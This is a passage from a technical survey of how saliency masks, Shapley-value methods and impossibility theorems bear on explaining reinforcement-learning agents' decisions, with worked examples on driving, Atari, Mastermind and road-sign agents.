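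The difference arises partly because a label can stay the same while its probability changes greatly. One classifier was 60% confident that a photograph showed a washbasin. A small set of pixels kept the label but with only 4% confidence, and a larger set that passed both tests raised the confidence to about 76%. Matching the original 60% took 82% of the image, because some of the added pixels lowered the confidence. Similarly, a map that preserves only a policy's preferred action can omit features that made the action less likely. Anyone testing coverage therefore has to state whether the output is the chosen action or its probability, and how small a change to ignore.

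A sufficient set of pixels can also stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. In another photograph, Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that, with everything else blacked out, the classifier labelled "ladybug", as it did the full image. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt.

### More than one sufficient set

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter form of sufficiency, in which the output must stay the same whatever values the other features take. The paper checks this with a verifier, a program that either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. Its smallest example is a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1 and all currently 1. Fixing the third input guarantees the output, and so does fixing the first two together. The shortest explanation therefore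 names only the third input and omits the first two, even though they could have produced the same output without it.

The method was applied to trained reinforcement-learning agents, including one type that moves around a grid using eight input features per step. An explanation was a set of features whose values guaranteed every action in a stretch of play. For 931 such stretches, a greedy search produced explanations averaging 18 features, none of which could be dropped without losing the guarantee. A search for the smallest possible explanation averaged 7. The difference shows how much the size of an explanation depends on which sufficient set a method finds.

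Redundancy across time adds to the problem. If a feature's value at one step determines its value at the next, the shortest explanation can drop the second occurrence, even though the network reads it again. Bassan and colleagues count this as an improvement because it shortens explanations, but anyone asking what the network uses at the second step gets an incomplete answer.

Statisticians draw a similar distinction when choosing variables for a predictive model. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) separates the "minimal optimal" problem of finding a small set that predicts as well as possible from the "all relevant" problem of finding every variable that carries information about the outcome. A few genes may be enough for a diagnostic test, but a biologist studying how a cancer develops wants all the genes involved. Learned masks solve something like the first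 problem for a single decision, whereas coverage completeness requires solving the second.

### Hiding frames from an Atari agent

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence that these omissions matter for real policies. In their frame-masking tests, they hid part of the content of some of an Atari agent's four stacked frames, the newest of which is frame 4.

| Frames masked | Effect on the agent's return |
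|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | No obvious drop |
| 4 alone | A larger drop |
| 3 and 4 | A larger drop still |
| 1, 2 and 3 | No collapse |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Close to collapse |
| All four | Close to collapse |

Masking frame 4 alone weakened the agent, but masking frames 2 and 3 as well left it nearly unable to play. If the frames contributed independently, the extra masking would have done little further harm. A method that removes one frame at a time would give frames 2 and 3 scores near zero. A mask trained to be small might leave them out too, because the agent can manage without them while the newest frame is intact. Both methods would miss that the agent depends on the older frames when the newest is missing.

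Shi and colleagues then trained a new mask network for each way of masking the frames. When frame 3 or frame 4 was masked, the new maps highlighted the earlier frames more strongly. The agent's weights had not changed, although Shi and colleagues describe this result as the agent shifting its attention. A simpler reading is that the new mask networks could not use the features highlighted most strongly in the original map and found others that produced similar behaviour. Those other features were available all along, but the original map had shown them only faintly.

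Part of the collapse may be a reaction to odd images, because the masked frames were unlike anything the agent had met in training, and masking more of them made the input stranger. Shi and colleagues argue against this by noting that agents played well when TSCI's masks hid most of the background. But training had selected those masks because the agent behaved normally with them. Masking equally large patches of background in the same frames would be a better control. The results also do not show which frames caused any particular action, because the researchers measured return, which combines thousands of actions.

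A separate test gives some support to the idea that the older frames carry useful information. Shi and colleagues trained new agents with a recurrent memory on one, two, three or four stacked frames. The agents did better with more frames, and those given only the current frame did badly. Because these were different agents, the test does not show whether the original policy used the older frames.

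TSCI's masked agents earned returns that matched or exceeded those of the originals, which shows that the visible features were enough for good play. The hidden features may still have influenced the original agents' decisions. For example, if a car brakes for either a red light or a stopped car, and a junction has both, the car will drive just as safely when a mask hides one of them. Comparing returns tests only reward matching (whether the agent earns as much reward as before), so a mask can pass the test while hiding causes of the agent's actions.

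### The cost of a clean map

Coverage completeness conflicts with the wish for a map that highlights only a few features, much as recall conflicts with precision in a search engine. Here, precision is the share of highlighted features that are causes, and recall is the share of causes that the map highlights. The saliency criterion requires high precision and correctly ordered scores, while coverage completeness requires 100% recall.

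In learned masks, the sparsity penalty controls the trade-off. Let $D(K)$ be the mismatch between the policy's outputs on the masked and full observations when the mask keeps the set $K$. If feature $i$ covers $s_i$ pixels and each pixel costs $\beta$, keeping the feature lowers the loss only if

$$D(K \setminus \{i\}) - D(K) > \beta s_i$$

A weak cause that covers 10 pixels and reduces the mismatch by 0.02 is not worth keeping once the penalty $\beta$ exceeds 0.002 per pixel. Raising the penalty removes clutter from the map, but it also removes weak causes, and any positive penalty removes fully redundant causes.

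Formby and colleagues trained an image classifier together with its masks and measured the effect of sparsity. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the classifier identified 67.2% of masked images correctly with the sparsity term and 74.9% without it. The sparse masks had evidently hidden information that a classifier could use, but without the sparsity term the masks kept almost the whole image and so explained nothing. Formby and colleagues say that their masks show features sufficient for a prediction, not everything that contributed to it.

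The same choice arises when someone selects a set of features using scores from a method that doesn't train a mask. In an invented example, four features cause a Breakout policy's decisions. The ball scores 0.60, the paddle 0.30 and a gap in the bricks 0.08. The fourth, the ball's position in an older frame, scores 0 because it is redundant. Two irrelevant features, the side wall and the life counter, score 0.05 and 0.02 because of side effects of the removal rule.

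| Lowest score included | Features highlighted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.07 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 60% | 75% |
| 0 | 6 | 67% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.07 recovers the gap in the bricks, which is a weak cause. Lowering it further adds only irrelevant features until the map includes everything. The redundant cause has the same score as a feature the policy ignores, so no useful threshold recovers it, and finding it requires a different test.

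### Why recall is hard to measure

Precision is easier to check than recall, because a tester can take each highlighted feature and look for an intervention that shows it matters. Recall is the number of causes found divided by the total number of causes, and nobody knows that total for an ordinary trained policy, because counting every cause would require already having a complete explanation. Finding one omitted cause proves that a saliency map is incomplete, but failing to find one may only mean that the tester tried the wrong combinations of features.

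Shi and colleagues tried to get around this by treating hand-marked lane lines as the "true" features in their driving tests of SSINet. The share of the lines that a mask keeps is its recall only if the lines are the causes. The share of the background that it hides can be high even when its precision, the share of kept pixels that are causes, is low. Suppose that 500 of a screen's 10,000 pixels are causes, and a mask keeps 400 of them along with 950 background pixels. It hides 90% of the background, but only about 30% of the pixels it keeps are causes.

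A greater problem is that the marked lines were what people expected a driver to use. For agents trained with two of the three algorithms tested, the masks kept almost all the lines but also much of the background, and these agents drove worse. Shi and colleagues counted the background as an error in the agents' attention. But if those agents did steer partly by the background, it was one of the causes of their decisions, and a mask that hid it would have scored better on the researchers' measures while explaining less.

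Researchers working with text have run into the same difficulty. DeYoung and colleagues point out that the evidence people mark to justify an answer is often sufficient but not exhaustive. For some datasets, they collected annotations of all the supporting evidence so that recall could measure comprehensiveness more directly. This recall still measures only whether an explanation finds the evidence that a person sees, and they treat whether the model relied on that evidence as a separate question. Recall has a clear meaning only on benchmarks where the causes are known in advance.

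Measuring comprehensiveness on the model itself avoids human judgement, but the score depends on how the model reacts to edited inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this by adding a detector that recognises whether the input is the original text, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining words, and adjusting the model's confidence accordingly. This improves the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing the predictions or explanations for the original texts. An ordinary Atari agent has no such detector, but its training did not determine how it should respond to partly erased screens.

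### Searching for omitted causes

With $n$ features, there are $2^n$ sets to remove. Running the policy with each set removed finds every cause under the chosen removal rule. At one millisecond per run, a single screen with 20 objects would take about 17 minutes, and one with 40 objects would take about 35 years. Averaging over many replacement values multiplies these times. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set meets their definitions is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

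Searches that use less computation provide only part of the guarantee. The table compares them for one decision and 20 objects, using a single replacement value for each object.

| Search | Runs of the policy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each object alone | 20 | Every fully redundant cause |
| Remove every set of up to three objects | 1,350 | Causes whose effect appears only when three or more others are gone |
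| Drop objects greedily while the action stays the same | 20 | Causes outside the one sufficient set it finds |
| Find a sufficient set by backward selection, remove it and repeat | 210 for the first set | Causes that work only together with an object already removed |
| Remove every possible set | 1,048,576 | None |

Removing objects one at a time finds a sufficient set only in favourable cases. *MinShap* (2026) uses a one-at-a-time definition to choose variables because searching all subsets is infeasible, and notes that the result matches the smallest predictive set only under assumptions that make this set unique. Two redundant causes violate those assumptions because either one is sufficient. Removing sets of up to three objects does better because it finds every cause with a responsibility of at least 1/3, in Nashed and colleagues' terms, provided that the removal rule can create the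 necessary contingency.

The greedy search used by Bassan and colleagues starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. For the car that brakes for a red light or a stopped car, the search drops whichever of the two it tries first and keeps the other as the explanation. Either one is a correct sufficient set, but the search order determines which cause the explanation omits.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) looks for several sufficient sets instead of one. Its method removes features one by one, each time choosing the feature whose loss lowers the output least, and then rebuilds a small sufficient set from the last features removed. It hides that set and starts again, stopping when the remaining features no longer produce the decision. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for the model to predict a high aroma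 score. In the driving example with two redundant causes, it would find both the red light and the stopped car.

Carter and colleagues call the result complete because the decision changes once all the sets are hidden. This is stronger than finding one sufficient set, but it is not coverage completeness, because the sets cannot overlap. Suppose a car brakes if the car ahead is near and is either slowing or showing its brake lights. The method might find "near and slowing" first. Once those two features are hidden, the brake lights alone do not make the car brake, so the search ends without finding them. The method also returns nothing when the policy would make the same decision on the average input. It would therefore give no explanation for a car that keeps driving, even if a green light was one of the reasons.

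Grouping the input into a few large features makes an exhaustive search practical but loses detail. Four frames can be masked in only 16 ways, and Shi and colleagues discuss nine of them, including the case with nothing masked. They do not discuss masking frames 1, 3 and 4 together. Comparing that case with masking only frames 3 and 4 would show whether the oldest frame helps the agent when the two newest are missing, but not which object in that frame the agent uses.

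## Completeness as scores that add up

Many methods aim for a property that is also called completeness but has nothing to do with finding every cause. Additive completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none:

$$\sum_{i \in F} \phi_i = v(F) - v(\emptyset)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are present, under some removal rule. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

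Completeness alone is a weak requirement. The car that brakes for a red light or a stopped car does so with probability 1 when all three features are present and 0 when all three are set to 0, so the scores must sum to 1. A score of 1 for the wet road and 0 for the other two would meet this requirement, even though the wet road has no effect on braking. We need another rule to divide the total among the features.

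### Shapley values

The usual rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. If the participants join one at a time, each can be credited with the rise in the total when they join. A participant's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining.

Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different sizes.

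For a policy, the participants are features, and joining means that the feature's actual value becomes known:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $C$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. In any single order, the changes add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, so their averages over all orders do too. Shapley values therefore always have additive completeness.

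In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) worked out what Shapley values mean for an agent and named their framework SVERL. Other researchers had already run the SHAP package on policies, and some had scored the action itself. This doesn't work when actions are only labels. If left, stay and right are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the average of left and right is "stay". SVERL avoids this by scoring the probability of a particular action.

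The 2025 version of the framework sets out four axioms for these scores:

- **Efficiency.** The scores sum to the difference between the action's probability with all features known and with none known.
- **Linearity.** If an agent follows one policy part of the time and another policy the rest of the time, each feature's score is the same mixture of its scores under the two policies.
- **Symmetry.** Two features get equal scores if they change the probability by the same amount, whichever other features are known.
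- **Nullity.** A feature scores 0 if it never changes the probability, whichever other features are known.

Only Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. Beechey and colleagues also claim, wrongly, that nullity follows from the other three. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it gives the wet road a third of the credit for the braking.

The axioms constrain how the scores relate to $v$, not to the network, so what they guarantee about a policy depends on the removal rule that defines $v$.

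### A road sign with two cues

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that turns right at a junction. The road sign there shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. Agent A follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Agent B turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the 10 miles. Each agent picks a direction at random when it sees none of the cues it uses.

| Features known | Agent A turns right | Agent B turns right |
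|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two features can be added in only two orders. For agent A, learning the direction raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 in both orders, and learning the distance never changes it, so the direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0. For agent B, whichever cue comes first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each cue scores 0.25. Both pairs of scores sum to 0.5. For turning left, the scores have the same sizes but are negative.

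The two agents act identically whenever the full sign is visible, so watching them drive would not distinguish them. Their scores differ only because they act differently when part of the sign is hidden. The removal rule has to define this behaviour, because a trained policy doesn't specify it.

SVERL mainly uses conditional averaging over the states the agent visits. On this route, the vehicle meets two signs equally often, one with a right arrow and 10 miles and the other with a left arrow and 2 miles. Either cue identifies the sign and the turn, so each scores 0.25, even if the policy never reads the distance. Conditional averaging therefore gives agent A the same scores as agent B. Marginal averaging would give agent A 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, but only by testing the policy on a sign with a left arrow and 10 miles, which does not exist on the route.

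Beechey and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear interpretation. They also argue that it matters little whether unused features score exactly zero, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. This second argument is weak because it doesn't address the size of the error. Even if a network used the distance only very slightly, the distance would still score 0.25, half of the total. Beechey and colleagues also warn that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms", and in this example the distance's score is no evidence that changing the distance would change the turn.

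Conditional averaging also limits global explanations. For the action of turning right, the direction scores +0.25 at the first sign and −0.25 at the second, where the vehicle turns left. These scores average to zero, and Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's score for an action always averages to zero over the states the agent visits. A global ranking therefore needs another measure, such as the average absolute score.

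### Credit for redundant causes

Shapley values improve on methods that remove one feature at a time, which give both the red light and the stopped car a score of zero. Suppose absent features are set to 0. In half of the orders in which features can be added, the red light comes before the stopped car and raises the probability of braking from 0 to 1. In the other half, it changes nothing. The same is true of the stopped car, so each scores 0.5, and the wet road scores 0. Redundant causes get credit because the average includes sets of features without the other cause.

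The next table also covers the two averaging rules, again assuming that the car brakes in 50% of all recorded moments and in 70% of those with a wet road.

| Removal rule | Red light | Stopped car | Wet road | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder of 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.067 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up exactly, including the one that gives credit to a feature the policy ignores. Scores can therefore add up correctly even when the removal rule is a poor choice. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive method depends on choices like the removal rule, and that papers should report them alongside the scores.

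Different policies can have the same scores even when the removal rule is fixed. For the car that brakes only when both causes are present, with a placeholder of 0, whichever cause is added second raises the probability of braking from 0 to 1, so each cause again scores 0.5. Removing the light has an effect of 0 for the first car and 1 for the second, so reading 0.5 as that effect would be wrong for both.

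A feature's contributions can also cancel out. Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors and brakes only if exactly one of them fires, because in training both fired together only under bridges. Both are firing now, so the car doesn't brake. Adding the first sensor raises the probability of braking from 0 to 1, and adding the second lowers it back to 0, so each sensor's contribution, averaged over the two orders, is zero. The scores have additive completeness, since $0 + 0 = 0$. But switching off either sensor would make the car brake, so both are but-for causes. An explanation that listed only features with nonzero scores would omit both sensors and therefore lack coverage completeness.

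### A theorem about complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in these examples is general for one important kind of question, namely how the output behaves as a feature moves within a range around its current value. For example, someone might ask whether a car becomes more or less likely to brake as its speed rises slightly.

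In their setup, a person sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. Guessing thus always produces a total of 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of using the scores can do better:

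$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete, meaning that the scores sum to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, which is a chosen set of comparison inputs.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that it would get from its own function alone.
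3. The baseline includes values of the feature just outside the range in question. If the baseline is the training data, a single suitable example is enough.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in either way inside the range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Shapley values with marginal averaging meet the first two premises, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the model. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and baseline values.

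An invented policy whose only input is the car's speed illustrates the proof. At the current speed of 50 km/h, the car brakes with probability 0.5. The baseline contains two equally common speeds, 50 and 80 km/h. Because speed is the only feature, completeness means its score must equal 0.5 minus the average braking probability at those two speeds.

| Policy | Change in braking probability per km/h, near 50 | Braking probability at 80 | Score for speed |
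|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.01 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| 4 | +0.01 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Policies 1 and 2 have the same score, although they respond to a small change of speed in opposite ways. Policies 3 and 4 respond identically near 50 but have opposite scores. The score depends on what the policy does at 80, even though the question was about speeds near 50. For any local behaviour and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with both, by changing the function outside the local range until its average has the required value. The construction extends to models with many features by linearity.

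A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues found researchers treating scores near zero as evidence of insensitivity. For example, in a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a measure of survival.

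The gradient would give the right answer for all four policies in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can do so in general if the range is small enough, but it has no such guarantee for larger changes.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns worst cases, so real networks could be easier to interpret than it suggests. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded the outputs. Then they checked whether the attribution scores predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but all the methods were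 close to guessing on images.

The problem also occurs in much simpler models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$, drawing $a$ from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score differed from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ for a quarter to a half of the curves.

None of the experiments used reinforcement-learning policies, so they do not show how often Shapley values would mislead someone about a trained agent. The theorem still applies to any policy network that meets its premises.

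The theorem also does not show that Shapley values are wrong by their own definition. The score of +0.2 for policy 3 correctly indicates that the car is more likely to brake at its current speed than on average over the baseline. The mistake is treating this comparison as a prediction about small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues left conditional Shapley values, the main version in SVERL, for future work. These values can violate the second premise by giving credit to a feature whose own function is constant. But they still have the underlying problem, because the policies in the table have only one feature, so conditional and marginal averaging agree, and both give policies 1 and 2 the same score.

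Later papers have misdescribed the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey say it proves that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But Shapley values with marginal averaging are both complete and linear. The theorem instead limits what anyone can infer from such scores.

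### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, a tester can draw random values from the relevant range and check whether any of them changes the output by a meaningful amount. This test never flags a model whose output stays constant over the range. It can miss a response, but this becomes less likely with each run, provided that there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change:

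$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest response that matters, $\delta$ is the width of the range, $L$ is the limit on steepness, and $n$ is the number of runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, the formula gives 92% after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features and the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would give a sensitivity of over 90%. At one millisecond per run, this would take about 20 seconds.

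More specific questions can take much less computation to answer. The car that needs one cause and the car that needs both have identical Shapley values under a placeholder of 0, but a single run with the light set to 0 distinguishes them. But the tester must already know what to ask, the steepness of a trained network is often unknown, and the altered inputs may still be unlike anything in the policy's training.

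### Ranking correlated features

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, about rankings of features by their overall importance. They consider supervised models with collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated with one another. Training the same kind of model again from a different random starting point can reverse the order of two such features. The theorem is that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

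- **Faithful.** The ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- **Complete.** The ranking decides the order of every pair of features, without ties.

Caraker and colleagues call a ranking "complete" when it orders every pair of features, and they point out in a footnote that this has nothing to do with sums. It also differs from coverage completeness, since a complete ranking can still put a cause at the bottom.

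Suppose that one trained model relies more on feature $j$ and another relies more on feature $k$. A complete ranking must place one of them first, say $j$. A stable ranking must then place $j$ first for the second model too, but a faithful ranking of that model must place $k$ first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that training can produce both models. Caraker and colleagues argue that it will if the training procedure is random and treats the two features symmetrically. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They also derive a formula for the imbalance in credit between correlated features in boosted decision trees (models that add up many small trees). At a correlation of 0.9, the simplest version of the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending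 on tree depth. The evidence for the reversals is therefore stronger than the evidence for their predicted size.

As a remedy, they recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the sizes of the models' Shapley values, and reporting a tie when the data do not favour either feature. The averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which suits someone who will keep retraining.

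The theorem does not apply to post-hoc explanation of one fixed policy, because such an explanation need not hold for any other policy. A ranking for a single policy can be both faithful and complete in these senses. But "faithful" here only means that the ranking agrees with the importance scores, so any errors in the scores carry over to the ranking.

The result does matter for claims about a whole type of agent. Consecutive Atari frames are highly correlated, so two Breakout agents that play equally well might rely on different frames. If so, ranking the frames for one agent would not establish which frame such agents generally use.

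### Approximating the values with FastSVERL

The examples so far have had at most three features. Calculating exact Shapley values for a policy with $n$ features requires $v$ for all $2^n$ sets of features, and under conditional averaging each value of $v$ is an average over matching states. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states, and described this as close to the feasible limit.

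In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) replace the exact calculation with two trained networks. Their method, FastSVERL, explains action probabilities in three steps.

The first network estimates $v$. Its input is a state in which some features have been replaced by a special value that never occurs in the game, and it is trained to predict the policy's action probability for the full state. Many full states look the same once some of their features are hidden, so the network learns the average of their probabilities, which is the conditional rule's $v$. The special value works as a sign of missing information here because this network is trained with it. The policy itself never receives an altered state.

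The second network takes a state and an action and outputs a score $\hat\phi_i$ for every feature at once. Training draws random sets of features and penalises the gap between the sum of their scores and their joint effect:

$$\mathbb{E}_C\Big[\big(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i\big)^2\Big]$$

If the sets have suitable sampling weights and the scores must add up to the right total, the Shapley values minimise this error. The network's raw scores may not add up, so a final correction divides any shortfall equally among the features:

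$$\phi_i = \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{|F|}\Big(v(F) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in F} \hat\phi_j\Big)$$

The corrected scores always have the required sum, however inaccurate the individual scores are, so additive completeness can't be used to check the approximation. The correction can also give credit to a feature whose raw score was correctly zero.

Beechey and Şimşek measured the accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute exact values. In explanations of the agent's expected return, the estimates of $v$ and the final scores both reached a mean squared error below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large next to a score like the 0.25 in the road-sign example. The final scores were less accurate when the second network learned from estimates of $v$ instead of exact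 values.

They then trained the networks to explain action probabilities in larger versions of the game:

| Features | States, at least | Updates for the first network | Updates for the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

An exact calculation with 36 features would involve about 69 billion sets for each state, so the nearly constant number of updates is encouraging. But nobody can compute the true scores for these games, and the second network's low training error shows only that it agrees with the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. In a separate grid world, the number of updates rose with the number of states, but adding features made little difference when the number of states stayed the same.

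Beechey and Şimşek did not record the hardware or running time, so the updates cannot be converted into hours or money. Most of the computation happens before the first explanation, since the trained network scores every feature of a new state in a single pass. They also tested a faster version without the first network, which replaces each estimate of $v$ with the policy's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. In the small Mastermind game, this version halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values of $v$.

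Finding a matching state is easy in a game with 53 states, but not with Atari screens. Beechey and Şimşek describe a related problem with continuous, high-dimensional observations, where an agent's recorded experience includes only a sparse sample of the states it might visit. They suggest training another model to fill in the gaps.

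## Explaining an action, a return or a prediction

Most of the methods described so far score features by their effect on the agent's next action. A tester may instead want to know which features affect how much reward the agent earns. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation can target. Behaviour is the probability that the policy takes a particular action. An outcome is a consequence of acting, which they measure as the expected return. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer. A feature can matter for one target and not for another.

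### A junction where both turns are equally long

In the road-sign example, the vehicle turns right at the first sign (right arrow, 10 miles) and left at the second (left arrow, 2 miles). At the first sign, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. Each action gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the return from the first sign is 8 either way. At the second sign, turning left gives a return of 9, while turning right takes the vehicle off the map and gives −1.

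To explain the outcome at one sign, SVERL hides some cues there and lets the policy act normally everywhere else. The vehicle chooses its turn using its average action probabilities given the cues it can still see. With no cues at the second sign, it turns each way half the time, for an expected return of $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4$. Either cue alone restores the return to 9, so the two cues share the difference of 5 equally.

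To explain a prediction, SVERL keeps the vehicle's actions the same and hides the cues from an observer who estimates the return. An observer who knows the route but can't see the sign would estimate 8.5, the average of 8 and 9.

| Sign | Target | Both cues known | Neither known | Score of each cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right arrow, 10 miles | Probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Right arrow, 10 miles | Expected return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
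| Right arrow, 10 miles | Estimate of the return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Left arrow, 2 miles | Probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Left arrow, 2 miles | Expected return | 9 | 4 | +2.5 |
| Left arrow, 2 miles | Estimate of the return | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 |

The first sign changes which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels. It also lowers the estimated return, because it shows that the vehicle still has a long way to go. Its score for that estimate reflects the information it provides, not an effect on the return, since repainting the sign to read 2 miles would not bring the destination any closer.

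Games give similar results. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the expected return is zero in every position. No square helps to predict the return, so all the prediction scores are zero. But when the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent must block, the outcome scores are highest for those two marks, because an agent that could not see them might lose.

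The scores can also have opposite signs. Beechey and colleagues used a version of Mastermind with four possible codes. After the agent's first guess, a clue left two codes possible. The clue's behaviour and outcome scores were positive because it helped the agent choose a good second guess. Its prediction score was negative because a different clue would have left only one possible code and led to a higher expected return.

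Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies ran the SHAP package on an agent's value function, which explains a prediction, not the agent's behaviour. Mott and colleagues found that an agent's estimate of $V$ in Ms. Pac-Man responded mostly to the score display. This finding also concerns a prediction, and the display may have had no effect on the agent's moves.

Outcomes are the hardest target to compute because an expected return depends on everything that happens afterwards, whereas a single run of the network gives an action probability or a value estimate. Beechey and Şimşek note that an exact calculation would mean solving a separate problem for every combination of a state and a set of hidden features. FastSVERL instead trains one value network that takes the state to explain and the set of known features as inputs. Getting the training data is difficult because recordings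 of the original agent may contain few of the actions it would take with features hidden, and collecting new ones requires more interaction with the environment.

### The case for matching rewards

SSINet and TSCI train masks to reproduce the agent's actions, an approach called action matching. Yang and colleagues object that agents are trained to earn reward, not to produce particular actions. In their example, a car can avoid an oncoming vehicle by steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15. Both actions earn the same reward, but a mask trained on actions may keep extra features just to reproduce the exact angle, which they compare to overfitting.

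In their other example, two agents both move right, one to catch a ball in the middle of the screen and one to dodge a ball on the left. They argue that action matching would explain both moves in the same way. This follows only if the two agents have the same network, because the mask depends on how the frozen policy responds to each part of the screen. An agent trained to catch balls would normally respond differently from one trained to dodge them. If the networks were identical, the same features would cause both moves, even though the moves had different purposes.

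Yang and colleagues propose reward matching instead. Their method, RL-in-RL (short for "RL interpreting RL"), uses a mask network much like SSINet's. At each step it compares two rewards:

$$r_t = R\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big), \qquad r'_t = R\big(s_t, \pi(m_t \odot s_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the observation, $m_t$ is the mask, $\pi$ is the frozen policy and $R$ is the environment's reward. The mask hides pixels from the policy but leaves everything on the road in place, so both rewards come from the same situation.

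Action matching can train its mask by gradient descent because the action is a differentiable function of the masked image. The gradient measures how a small change to each mask value would affect the mismatch. The reward comes from a simulator that returns a number without a formula to differentiate, so the derivative of the reward with respect to the action isn't available.

Reinforcement learning deals with this problem routinely, since agents learn from rewards that they cannot differentiate. RL-in-RL therefore treats the mask network as the learner in a new task, with a reward of its own:

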